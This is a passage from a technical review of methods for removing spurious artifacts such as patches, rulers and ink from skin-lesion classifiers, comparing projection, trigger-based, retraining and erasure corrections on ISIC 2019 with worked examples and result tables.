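Projecting at a deeper layer does not always work better. In photographs, Anders and colleagues found that simple artifacts with a fixed position, such as a gray border, were easier to remove at layer 4, while variable ones, such as a mannequin's head, were easier to remove at layer 10. Dreyer and colleagues consider the best choice of layer an open question. One risk of projecting near the output is that the network may no longer separate "has a patch" from "is a nevus", since its task is to predict only whether the lesion is a nevus.

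#### Why the test is partly circular

Anders and colleagues added and removed the same direction. Adding any multiple of v changes only an image's position along v, and projection then overwrites that position:

h(a + cv) = h(a)

This holds for every direction, including directions unrelated to patches. At layer 0, for example, projection brought the probability back from 0.38 to 0.83, although the direction did not represent a patch.

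If the researchers added the direction as a plain shift, the probabilities after projection are those that the corrected network gives to the unaltered images. In that case, projection did little harm at layers 4 and 10, lowering the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.96. However, the network had trained on most of these images and already gave their correct diagnoses probabilities close to 1, so projection may do more harm on new images.

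Anders and colleagues acknowledge in their experiments on photographs that undoing the addition is not enough to show success, so they also checked what the direction represents. Adding it at layers 4 and 10 raised the nevus probability, but a direction for children's moles could have the same effect. The heatmaps on patches are more specific evidence, but the paper shows them for only three nevi, and Dreyer and colleagues later found that such maps can look right even when the direction is poorly aligned.

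Anders and colleagues avoided the circularity in a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, where the networks had learned to associate a color with a particular digit. They colored the test images directly instead of adding a direction to the activations. The corrected networks did better than the originals on colored digits, while projecting out random directions greatly reduced accuracy. The equivalent for skin images would be to run Nauta and colleagues' patch-insertion test before and after projection. Anders and colleagues did not do this, and they report neither accuracy nor sensitivity for the corrected ISIC network.

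## What does projection do to melanoma detection?

Projection gives every image the same position along the artifact direction, including images that never had the artifact. If that direction also carries information about the diagnosis, all images lose some of it. In one network trained on ISIC 2019, this probably reduced melanoma sensitivity to zero.

### When the direction is tilted

The network in the earlier worked example computes a nevus score of a1 + a2 + 0.5, and a patch raises a1. Suppose the developers estimate the patch direction as v = (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), with the reference point z still at (0, 0). A melanoma without a patch has activations (0, −1) and a score of −0.5, so the network detects it. Its position along v is 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6, and projection moves it to

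h(a) = (0, −1) + 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.48, −0.64)

The score is now 0.48 − 0.64 + 0.5 = 0.34, so the network labels the melanoma a nevus. The image never had a patch, and the correction alone caused the error. With a patch, the same melanoma scores −0.02 after projection, and the network barely detects it. Testing only patched melanomas would therefore miss the problem.

Building the projection into the network's weights makes the damage easier to see. The corrected score is

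nevus score = −0.12 × a1 + 0.16 × a2 + 0.5

The weight of a1 is now close to zero, as the developers intended. But a2, which separates melanomas from nevi in this example, has also lost 84% of its weight. A clean nevus at (0, 1) used to score 2 points higher than the melanoma and now scores only 0.32 higher. Moving the threshold to 0.5 would separate these two lesions again, but real scores vary for many other reasons, and that variation can easily obscure a gap this small.

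In general, let u be the direction from melanomas to nevi and w the weights of the next step. Moving an image one unit along u changes its score by w·u before projection, and by

w·u − (w·v)(v·u)

afterwards. The second term disappears only if v and u are perpendicular or the next step ignores v. When the artifact direction overlaps with the direction that separates the diagnoses, removing one removes part of the other.

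The projected scores also depend on the reference point z. If z were the average nevus (0, 1), projection would give the clean melanoma a score of 1.18. The gap between the two lesions would still be 0.32, but both would be well on the nevus side.

A direction might tilt like this because developers estimated it badly, for instance from a patch-free group that includes melanomas. It might also tilt because the network has learned to treat patches as a sign of a nevus. Such a network may respond to a patch partly by moving the image's representation towards those of nevi, in which case even a perfect estimate of the direction would overlap with the diagnosis.

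### Three artifacts in ISIC 2019

Bareeva and colleagues measured the damage in three networks trained on ISIC 2019. They projected out the directions for patches, ink and bright reflections together, after the last convolutional layer. They used signal directions from pasted pairs. These are the results on clean images:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
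| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 79.4% | 21.5% |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 73.2% | 30.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 82.0% | 8.5% |

The benefit was small by comparison. In images with real artifacts, artifact relevance fell from 18.3% to 15.1% in VGG-16, and by about one point in the other two networks. Projection did little damage, however, in another comparison of several corrections on the same networks.

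In ResNet-18, pale skin and white patches of skin also scored high on the reflection direction, which suggests how the damage arises. White areas in a lesion can be a sign of regression, which is on the checklist dermatologists use. Projection moves white skin and glare to the same position along this direction, so the later layers lose any information it carried about either. A bad estimate of the direction is probably not the main cause, because the reflection direction had an average cosine of 0.62 with the change that a pasted reflection caused, compared with 0.41 for patches and ink in the same network.

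Removing more directions can do more harm. Using computer-generated images of ten bird species, Bareeva and colleagues added ten kinds of background object to images of one species, then projected out all ten artifact directions. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 3.6%, which is worse than guessing. In their supplement, one of these artifact directions has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average direction of a species in EfficientNet-B0.

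### What an F1 of 8.5% means

An accuracy of 51.5% is about what a network would get by labeling every image a nevus, since nevi make up 50.8% of ISIC 2019.

Suppose 51.5% of the clean test images show nevi and the network always answers "nevus". Its precision for nevi is then 0.515 and its recall is 1, which gives

F1 for nevi = 2 × 0.515 × 1 / (0.515 + 1) = 0.680

F1 is zero for the other seven diagnoses because the network never predicts them. Macro F1 is therefore 0.680 / 8 = 0.085, which matches the 8.5% that Bareeva and colleagues report for EfficientNet-B0. The corrected network had apparently stopped distinguishing between lesions, and its melanoma sensitivity was zero.

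This is an inference, since the paper reports neither sensitivity nor how F1 was averaged, but two other results for the same network support it. On test images with a pasted reflection, its accuracy was 51.7% and its F1 was 8.5%, which again fits a network that always predicts "nevus". On test images with real artifacts, its accuracy was 60.7% and its F1 was 18.9%, which fits the same behavior if those images cover only four diagnoses.

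The other two networks also lost most of their ability to recognize anything except nevi, though they did not collapse completely. If their F1 for nevi was at least 0.68, the average F1 for the other seven diagnoses was at most 0.15 in ResNet-18 and 0.26 in VGG-16. The F1 for melanoma could have been above or below that average, so the two networks' sensitivity for melanoma remains unknown.

The reference point z may explain why EfficientNet-B0 predicted "nevus" after projection. Bareeva and colleagues made the pasted pairs from clean images of nevus and benign keratosis, the diagnoses they had linked to the artifacts. If they averaged these images to get z, projection gave every melanoma the position of a typical benign lesion, much like setting z to (0, 1) in the example.

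### Projecting only when a trigger fires

Bareeva and colleagues' solution is to leave most images alone. Reactive Class Artifact Compensation (R-ClArC) projects only when an image meets a condition:

1. Run the image through the network, and record the predicted diagnosis and the activations at the chosen layer.
2. List the artifacts to remove. A class trigger adds an artifact if the network predicts a diagnosis linked to it. An artifact trigger adds it if a detector finds it in the activations. A combined trigger requires both.
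3. If the list is empty, keep the original prediction.
4. Otherwise, project out the directions of the listed artifacts only, and run the later layers again.

For ISIC 2019, Bareeva and colleagues linked patches to nevi, reflections to benign keratosis, and ink to both. The detectors were support vector machines. They tested on clean images and on a poisoned set in which every image had a pasted reflection. The table gives accuracy on both test sets.

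| Correction | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, poisoned | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, poisoned | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 50.1% | 79.5% | 20.1% | 85.3% | 57.9% |
| Project every image | 61.0% | 45.1% | 63.8% | 56.8% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Class trigger | 83.3% | 59.5% | 78.2% | 47.7% | 78.6% | 65.7% |
| Artifact trigger | 83.0% | 46.2% | 79.2% | 27.6% | 83.5% | 59.8% |
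| Both | 83.0% | 50.3% | 79.2% | 27.4% | 84.4% | 63.0% |

With the combined trigger, clean accuracy stayed within one point of the uncorrected network in all three cases.

Another advantage of the class trigger is that it can raise sensitivity to melanoma but not lower it. None of the three artifacts is linked to melanoma, so the trigger never fires when the network predicts melanoma, and any melanoma the network has detected stays detected. The same is true of the combined trigger, but not of the artifact trigger alone. This protection would not extend to an artifact that causes false alarms, as rulers did in Winkler and colleagues' tests. To correct those false alarms, developers would have to link rulers to melanoma, and projection would then run on melanomas the network had detected.

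R-ClArC helps little when its trigger fails to activate the projection. On the poisoned images, projecting every image raised VGG-16's accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%, but projecting only when the combined trigger activated raised it to just 27.4%. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such gaps to inaccurate triggers. The reflection detector for VGG-16 had classified 93.4% of held-out images correctly, but this did not guarantee that it would recognize pasted reflections. It had learned from real ones, which may look different.

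With the artifact trigger, ResNet-18 was also less accurate on poisoned images than with no correction (46.2% against 50.1%), which contradicts the paper's statement that R-ClArC consistently beat the uncorrected networks. Projecting every image lowered accuracy further, to 45.1%, so missed triggers are not the main problem here.

When the trigger fires, the image gets the same kind of projection as before, with the same side effects. On test images with real artifacts (56 of them, judging by the percentages), every version of the correction reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 83.9% to about 60%, which is no better than always predicting "nevus". So if a patch caused this network to misclassify a melanoma as a nevus, the class trigger would fire, but the second prediction might well be "nevus" again. Bareeva and colleagues did not test this case, as their poisoned images had reflections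 instead of patches.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) covers several related corrections but leaves out R-ClArC as too recent.

### Why a classifier's direction picks up the diagnosis

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study methods that train a linear classifier to detect an unwanted feature and then project out its direction, as the original P-ClArC did. They prove that this classifier can rely on other features even when the unwanted feature alone would be enough.

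Suppose the first activation depends only on the patch and the second only on how much the lesion resembles a nevus. Suppose also that the patched and unpatched images that are hardest to tell apart lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first activation alone separates them perfectly, with each image at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Weighting both activations equally increases that distance to 1.41. A support vector machine maximizes this distance, so it weights both equally, and its direction lies 45 degrees from the true patch direction.

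Kumar and colleagues show that this happens whenever the task features also separate the two groups among the images closest to the boundary. Projecting out the resulting direction then mixes the two kinds of feature. If the classifier used only the task features, projection damages them and leaves the unwanted feature unchanged.

Their experiments used text classifiers that they had trained not to use the unwanted feature, so a good correction should have changed nothing. They applied a method that repeats the projection with a new classifier each time. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted feature was negation words such as "never". Accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing at every correlation they tried except zero. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because in a synthetic task the classifier already depended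 on the unwanted feature more than at the start by the time accuracy first dropped, after about seven projections.

P-ClArC projects only once, so it avoids gradually removing all information, but even one projection can do damage. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that a correction does not make a clean classifier start using the unwanted feature. For skin images, developers could apply P-ClArC to a network trained on images without patches and see whether its predictions begin to depend on patches.

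### Erasing an artifact with the smallest change

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict a feature better than a constant guess if, and only if, the groups with and without the feature have the same average activations. Equal averages are sufficient because, for the usual (convex) losses, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every image's activations were replaced by its group's average. When the averages are equal, this replacement gives every image the same activations, so the classifier can't beat a constant guess.

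Many projections make the averages equal, including P-ClArC with the signal direction from the same images. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance. For a single artifact, its formula simplifies to

r(a) = a − v × [w·(a − ā)] / (w·v)

Here ā is the average activation, v is the signal direction, and w is the classifier direction, equal to the inverse of the covariance matrix times v. LEACE measures how much of the artifact an image contains using w, which detects it better than v does, then subtracts that amount along v, the direction in which the artifact shifts image activations.

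In the earlier example, two channels both respond to brightness, and a patch raises only the first. P-ClArC sets the first channel to a fixed value. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second channel (both measured from their averages), which is the best linear estimate of its value without the patch. After either method, the two channels together contain only the information in the second. But with LEACE, most of the brightness signal is still present in the first channel for later layers that use it.

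Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that this difference disappears if developers retrain a linear last layer without a penalty on large weights. All projections that remove the same direction then lead to the same predictions. The difference matters when the later layers stay unchanged, as in P-ClArC. For example, Belrose and colleagues saw a large difference when they erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with a perpendicular projection. Some increase was inevitable, since grammar helps to predict text.

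### The cost when artifact and diagnosis are correlated

Even LEACE distorts the malignancy score when the artifact is correlated with the diagnosis. In the archive download that Le and colleagues counted, 21% of lesions without a patch are malignant, and none of those with a patch are. Let d be the difference in average malignancy score between malignant and benign lesions. If patches had no effect on the score, lesions without a patch would score 0.21d higher on average than lesions with one, because they include all the cancers. Complete linear erasure forces the two averages to be equal. Benign lesions with a patch must then score 0.21d higher on average than benign lesions without one, so the patch becomes mild evidence of cancer. The only other way to equalize the averages is to make d zero, and then the score no longer separates the diagnoses.

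*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a feature is correlated with the label and has been fully erased from the activations, a linear score computed from them can't both separate the labels and give examples with the same label the same average score with and without the feature.

He and colleagues measured how much erasure hurt the detection of collapsed lungs on 19,237 chest X-rays. They erased information about chest tubes, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. After LEACE, the AUC of a retrained linear classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Part of that drop could be because the classifier had stopped using the tube as a shortcut. But the AUC also fell from 0.886 to 0.808 on images without tubes, so the erasure had removed useful information as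 well. The AUC of a small nonlinear network fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897.

Their alternative erases only the differences between images with and without the feature that share the same label. This raised the linear classifier's AUC to 0.865. The method needs examples of every combination of label and feature, but the ISIC archive download contains no melanomas with patches, so developers would have to paste them in. Pairs made by pasting already avoid the correlation in a similar way, because both images show the same lesion. Projection still did great damage in Bareeva and colleagues' networks, which suggests that the overlap was in the networks' representations and not just in the data used to estimate the directions.

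Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to reduce the overlap by adjusting the artifact direction until it is nearly perpendicular to the directions of other known features. They tested this on face photographs, using a network that had learned to associate a timestamp with blond hair. Projecting out the ordinary signal direction made the network slightly more accurate on images with a timestamp but much less accurate on clean ones. With the adjusted direction, the network did well on both. They did not test the method on skin images, where developers would first need labels for the diagnostic signs they wanted to protect.

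## Which correction does best on the same models?

The corrections are hard to rank across separate studies because most of the studies used different networks and test images. Researchers at Fraunhofer HHI compared several corrections on the same networks, trained on ISIC 2019, and found that the best method depended on the network and the artifact. Two of the methods they compared use an artifact direction, as projection does, but also retrain the later layers.

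### Retraining with an artifact direction

Anders and colleagues introduced Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation, or A-ClArC, together with P-ClArC. During retraining, A-ClArC adds the artifact direction to the activations of images from every diagnosis, so that the artifact stops predicting any one of them. Pasting rulers into both benign and malignant training images has the same purpose, but A-ClArC doesn't require editing any images. The formula is the one for projection with a different reference point:

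h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z₊)

Here z₊ is the average activation of images that have the artifact, so h moves an image along v to where a typical artifact image lies. Developers freeze the network up to the chosen layer, apply h to a random share of the training images, and train the later layers on the result.

Suppose 20% of nevi and no melanomas have a patch. If developers apply h to half of all images, 60% of nevi and 50% of melanomas will appear to have one. A patch is then weak evidence of a nevus instead of proof. Applying h to every image would remove this link, but all images would then have the same position along v during training, so the later layers would not be trained to ignore differences in that position.

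Dreyer and colleagues proposed Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which applies the gradient penalty of RRR to activations instead of pixels:

RR-ClArC penalty = (∇ₐf(a) · v)²

The gradient ∇ₐf(a) measures how the output score f changes with each activation. Its product with v is the rate at which the score changes as an image moves along the artifact direction. In the earlier example, the nevus score was a1 + a2 + 0.5 and the patch direction was (1, 0), so the gradient is (1, 1) and the penalty is 1. If training cuts the weight of a1 to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.01.

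For a network with several diagnoses, the penalty becomes

(∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

where m contains one number per diagnosis. To correct a single diagnosis, developers set its number to 1 and the others to 0. To correct all of them, they choose 1 or −1 at random for each diagnosis and image. Using only ones would let opposite effects cancel. If a step along v raises the nevus score by 1.5 and lowers the melanoma score by 1.5, the sum is zero and so is the penalty. With random signs, the penalty is 0 half of the time and 9 the other half, which averages to 4.5, the sum of the two squared effects.

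Retraining can repair some of the damage that projection does, but it still needs the right direction. With the tilted direction (0.8, 0.6), projection left the example network with weights of −0.12 and 0.16, and shrank the gap between a clean nevus and a clean melanoma from 2 points to 0.32. Retraining could scale these weights up to −0.75 and 1, which would restore the gap to 2 while keeping the penalty at zero. But a patch, which raises a1 by 3, would then lower the nevus score by 2.25.

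RR-ClArC also trains faster than RRR because it computes the gradient only back to the chosen layer. It added about 20% to the training time of a VGG-16 network, while RRR added 73%.

Dreyer and colleagues tested it on ISIC 2019 with the hidden text message from their alignment tests. They inserted the message into 8 to 12.5% of the melanoma training images, depending on the network, and into every image of the poisoned test set. The table gives accuracy.

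| Correction | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, poisoned | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, poisoned | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 34.9% | 81.8% | 56.8% | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| RRR | 76.7% | 42.8% | 78.7% | 61.1% | 83.1% | 68.7% |
| P-ClArC | 75.1% | 49.0% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 19.7% | 29.6% |
| A-ClArC | 75.2% | 49.5% | 77.1% | 65.0% | 77.7% | 72.8% |
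| RR-ClArC | 74.3% | 57.0% | 78.5% | 71.2% | 78.7% | 75.6% |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on poisoned images in all three networks. EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on clean images, with standard errors below one point, although Dreyer and colleagues write that RR-ClArC did not significantly hurt performance on them. RRR was at a disadvantage because the message covers the whole image, so RRR's mask also covered the lesion. Patches and rulers have a definite location, so the ranking may not hold for them.

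### Reveal to Revise

Pahde and colleagues tested corrections on real patches, rulers and ink in *Reveal to Revise*. The paper combines detection, correction and testing in a cycle of four steps:

1. Find the artifacts with SpRAy or Concept Relevance Propagation. A person checks the clusters or example images and decides which show an artifact.
2. Locate each artifact automatically. Train a linear classifier to detect it from the activations, multiply each activation by its weight in that classifier, and trace the products back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation. The heatmap shows which pixels led the classifier to detect the artifact, and a threshold turns it into a mask.
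3. Correct the network with RRR, CDEP, A-ClArC or P-ClArC.
4. Test the network on the original images and on a poisoned set with pasted artifacts. If the network still relies on an artifact, start again.

The second step produces the masks that RRR and CDEP need, so people don't have to draw them. But the same masks are also used to measure artifact relevance and to cut out artifacts for the poisoned images. If the masks miss part of an artifact, both the correction and the test may miss that part too.

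Pahde and colleagues trained three networks on 80% of ISIC 2019 and tested them on 10%. They used the remaining 10% to choose the strength of each penalty and the layer for A-ClArC and P-ClArC. For every method and for the uncorrected network, they retrained only the last fully connected layers, for ten passes through the data. They also changed RRR to penalize the share of the gradient that falls on the artifact instead of the gradient's size there, so shrinking all the gradients equally doesn't lower the penalty.

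These are the results for patches. CDEP has no entry for EfficientNet-B0 because existing implementations do not support it.

| Network | Correction | Artifact relevance | F1, poisoned | F1, original | Accuracy, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 45.5% | 59.7% | 73.9% | 80.1% |
| | RRR | 14.3% | 64.2% | 71.8% | 78.0% |
| | CDEP | 23.7% | 62.8% | 73.9% | 80.2% |
| | P-ClArC | 41.9% | 61.8% | 74.0% | 80.3% |
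| | A-ClArC | 42.8% | 62.4% | 70.3% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 33.1% | 68.2% | 79.1% | 83.3% |
| | RRR | 30.3% | 70.4% | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| | CDEP | 25.4% | 71.5% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| | P-ClArC | 32.0% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| | A-ClArC | 32.9% | 70.1% | 78.3% | 81.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 45.6% | 72.2% | 81.8% | 85.4% |
| | RRR | 34.5% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 84.6% |
| | P-ClArC | 41.3% | 73.1% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
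| | A-ClArC | 45.7% | 72.7% | 81.8% | 84.9% |

Pahde and colleagues consider RRR the most consistent method, and the table supports this. In VGG-16, RRR cut artifact relevance by two thirds and raised F1 on poisoned images by 4.5 points, but lowered it on the original images by 2.1 points. The gap between original and poisoned images shrank from 14.2 points to 7.6, and some of the remaining gap may come from patches pasted over the lesion.

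CDEP did slightly better than RRR on poisoned images in ResNet-18, but it lost 3.2 points on the original ones. P-ClArC had little effect in any network. The largest was a 2.1-point rise in F1 on poisoned images in VGG-16. The test set has only about 2,500 images, so differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

RRR's poor result in Rieger and colleagues' experiment therefore does not seem to reflect a general weakness of the method. Its training settings in that experiment were unusual, whereas here every method had the same training schedule.

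### Correcting ink, patches and rulers in turn

A network can learn several shortcuts, and correcting one might make it rely more on another. Pahde and colleagues checked this by using RRR on the VGG-16 network for ink, then for patches, then for rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network wouldn't relearn an artifact.

| Corrected so far | Relevance: ink | Relevance: patches | Relevance: rulers | Poisoned F1: ink | Poisoned F1: patches | Poisoned F1: rulers | Original accuracy |
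|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% | 80.1% |
| Ink | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 80.0% |
| Ink, patches | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 61.5% | 63.6% | 61.1% | 79.7% |
| Ink, patches, rulers | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 79.9% |

Correcting one artifact did not make the network rely more on the others. Penalizing ink also reduced the relevance of patches by 10 points, perhaps because the network uses some of the same internal features for both. All three corrections together lowered accuracy on the original images by only 0.2 points, less than the patch correction alone did in the previous table. Pahde and colleagues warn that new shortcuts might still appear if developers retrain more of the network.

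Predictions improved less than one would expect from the relevance figures. The relevance of ink fell by a fifth, but F1 on images with pasted ink rose by only 0.7 points. The relevance of rulers fell from 24.2% to 16.8% before the network had received any correction for them, but F1 on images with pasted rulers rose by only 0.6 points. A developer who looked only at heatmaps at that stage would have thought the ruler problem was partly solved. The ruler correction itself then raised F1 on these images by another 2.9 points.

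### Why did projection do so little harm here?

In *Reveal to Revise*, projecting out the patch direction lowered accuracy on the original images by at most 0.8 points. In the 2024 study by Bareeva and colleagues, projection lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points. Both studies used ISIC 2019 and the same three network designs but differed in several other ways.

One difference is that Pahde and colleagues projected out one direction at a time, while Bareeva and colleagues projected out three together. Removing more directions usually removes more information, but removing even one can greatly reduce accuracy. When Dreyer and colleagues projected out only the direction of the hidden message, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell by 21 points and EfficientNet-B0's fell to 19.7%. Melanomas make up 17.9% of ISIC 2019, so EfficientNet-B0 may have labeled nearly every lesion a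 melanoma. This would make sense if the reference point came from melanomas without the message, since Dreyer and colleagues had estimated the direction from melanoma images alone.

How the direction is estimated probably matters more. *Reveal to Revise* used the weights of a linear classifier, while the other two studies used signal directions. A classifier gives little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, so projecting out its direction usually removes less unrelated variation. In the earlier example of two channels that both respond to brightness, the signal direction was (1, 0) and the classifier direction was (1.25, −1). Projecting out the signal direction removes half of the variation within the groups, while projecting out the classifier direction removes only 11%. But the latter also leaves 62% of the patch's effect on the activations in place, which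 is partly why it is gentler.

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues may also have avoided severe damage from projection because they tried several layers and kept the one that did best on validation images. For patches, they chose the last convolutional layer in VGG-16 but earlier layers in the other two networks. Dreyer and colleagues always used the last convolutional layer, where projection badly harmed ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 but lowered VGG-16's score by only 1.1 points.

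Projection in *Reveal to Revise* hardly changed how the skin networks responded to artifacts. Pahde and colleagues also tested a much stronger artifact, the words "Clever Hans" printed on 10% of the melanoma training images. With the words on every test image, the uncorrected networks had F1 scores of 7.7%, 39.0% and 38.8%. After projection, the scores were 7.6%, 38.9% and 38.7%. RRR raised the scores to 39.2%, 70.4% and 65.8%.

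No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In *Reveal to Revise*, projecting out patches reduced accuracy on the original images only slightly, but it also did little to correct the networks, so the small loss is not good evidence that projection is safe. In the same paper, projecting out the printed words in a VGG-16 network that estimates children's age from hand X-rays cut its accuracy on the original images from 80.3% to 58.8%. The best case for projection is Dreyer and colleagues' VGG-16 network, whose accuracy rose by 14 points on poisoned images and fell by 1.1 points on clean ones.

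### A newer comparison

The results in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Pahde and colleagues, did not support that case. They inserted a black circle, like the view through a microscope, into 20% of the melanoma training images in ISIC 2019 and into every image in the poisoned test set. They then compared corrections in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, including R-ClArC, which applies its projection only when a trigger condition is met.

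| Correction | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, poisoned | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, poisoned | Transformer, clean | Transformer, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 25% | 87% | 28% | 81% | 27% |
| RRR | 82% | 73% | 84% | 51% | 77% | 59% |
| RR-ClArC | 82% | 64% | 86% | 76% | 81% | 31% |
| P-ClArC | 42% | 58% | 82% | 59% | 81% | 30% |
| R-ClArC | 84% | 59% | 87% | 60% | 81% | 30% |

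RRR did best on poisoned images in VGG-16 and the transformer, and RR-ClArC did best in ResNet-50. P-ClArC halved VGG-16's accuracy on clean images to 42%, which is worse than labeling every lesion a nevus. The corrected network was also more accurate on images with the circle than without it, so its predictions still depended on the circle. R-ClArC avoided almost all the loss of accuracy on clean images and did about as well as P-ClArC on poisoned ones.

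Pahde and colleagues point out that editing a trained network can suppress a bad strategy without teaching the network a better one. This helps explain why RR-ClArC, which retrains the network, was more accurate than projection on poisoned images in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. RRR also retrains the network, but it beat projection only in VGG-16 and the transformer.

The transformer results show that RR-ClArC can remove a network's sensitivity to a direction without making the network ignore the artifact. The correction reduced the output's average sensitivity to small steps along the circle direction from 1.47 to 0.00, as intended, but accuracy on poisoned images rose only from 27% to 31%. The estimated direction may have missed most of what the circle did to the activations, or the penalty may have removed the effect of small steps but not of the full change.

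In ResNet-50, artifact relevance was misleading in the opposite way. RRR barely reduced it, from 55% to 53%, but raised accuracy on poisoned images from 28% to 51%.

The paper also tested whether RRR needs accurate masks. The automatic masks traced only the border of the circle and overlapped little with the true area (a Jaccard index of at most 0.14 in VGG-16). With these masks, RRR still reached 73% on poisoned images in VGG-16, the same as with perfect masks. In ResNet-50, it reached 43% with automatic masks and 51% with perfect ones. A rough mask may be enough if it covers the part of the artifact that the network uses.

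Developers can also find more images with an artifact by ranking images by their position along a classifier direction and checking the top ones by hand. For patches and rulers in ISIC 2019, these rankings had AUCs of 0.97 or higher, and the top images included rulers that earlier annotators had missed.

#### What about melanomas?

None of these comparisons reports melanoma sensitivity separately. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* comes closest by reporting the share of other lesions that the uncorrected networks mislabeled as melanoma. For VGG-16, this share rose from 4% on clean images to 88% on images with the circle.

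These figures give a rough lower limit for sensitivity on the poisoned images. About 82% of ISIC 2019 images show something other than melanoma, and the network diagnosed at most 12% of those correctly, which accounts for at most 10 points of its 25% accuracy. At least 15 points must therefore come from melanomas, which make up 18% of the images. So the uncorrected network probably still detected at least 80% of melanomas with the circle, and its main problem was false alarms.

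A correction could therefore raise accuracy on these images while causing the network to miss more melanomas. The tests with the hidden message and the printed words have the same limitation, because the researchers inserted both into melanoma images during training. The patch experiment in *Reveal to Revise* tests the more dangerous error, in which an artifact makes a melanoma look benign. But its F1 scores do not show how many melanomas with patches the corrected networks detected.

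### Separating lesion and artifact without labels

All of these methods require someone to identify the artifact first. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalProto, a network designed to avoid this. It has two branches, one meant to represent the lesion and the other everything else, such as artifacts. A training penalty pushes the two representations to be statistically independent. The network compares the lesion representation with prototypes, which are typical examples taken from real training images. To make a diagnosis, it combines the lesion representation with each of 50 learned background prototypes and averages the resulting probabilities, so that no single background determines the diagnosis.

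On ISIC 2019, CausalProto reached an accuracy of 82.0% and a macro F1 of 72.0%, averaged over five training runs. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 78.0% and 65.0%. Without the independence penalty, CausalProto's macro F1 was 65.5%, so most of its F1 gain over the ResNet-50 depended on that penalty.

However, Jia and colleagues did not insert or remove patches, rulers or ink, and higher scores on ordinary test images don't show that the network has stopped using shortcuts. They also give no separate results for melanoma. The independence penalty doesn't control which branch encodes a patch, and because a patch helps to predict "nevus", training could well place it in the lesion branch.

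Jia and colleagues also report a purity score of 0.85 for the lesion prototypes, compared with 0.58 and 0.62 for two older prototype networks. Purity measures how consistently a prototype matches images of a single diagnosis. A prototype that responded only to colored patches could get a perfect score, because the patches labeled in ISIC 2019 occur only with nevi.

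## Do frozen pretrained features avoid the problem?

Instead of training a whole network on skin images, many developers now train only a small classifier. They run each image through a large model that another team has already trained, keep that model's weights frozen, and record the activations of a late layer as features. The classifier learns to predict diagnoses from these features. It is often a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the features.

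*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) uses this setup. Its frozen models include MONET and DermLIP, which were trained on skin images paired with text, and DINOv3, which was trained on ordinary photographs. MONET turns each image into 1,024 features, so a probe that separates malignant from benign lesions learns only 1,025 weights, one per feature plus a constant.

Correcting a classifier built on frozen features takes little compute, because developers compute the features only once. MONET's features for all 25,331 training images in ISIC 2019 would take up only about 100 megabytes. With the features saved, developers can drop images, rebalance the classes or add a penalty, and retrain the probe without special hardware.

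Freezing the model does not remove the shortcut. A probe can use patches if the features encode them and if patches predict the diagnosis in its training data, and freezing changes neither condition. The frozen model may have been pretrained without diagnosis labels, so it may not have learned to link patches with benign lesions, but the probe can still learn that link from the ISIC images.

### Retraining only the last layer

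Le and colleagues tested how much a new last layer can correct. They used Deep Feature Reweighting, a method based on the idea that ordinary training already produces good features and only weights them badly. It has two stages:

1. Train the whole network as usual. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on 1,914 malignant and 14,445 benign images. Patches appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones.
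2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set in which patches don't predict the diagnosis. This set had 120 malignant and 120 benign images, half of each with a patch.

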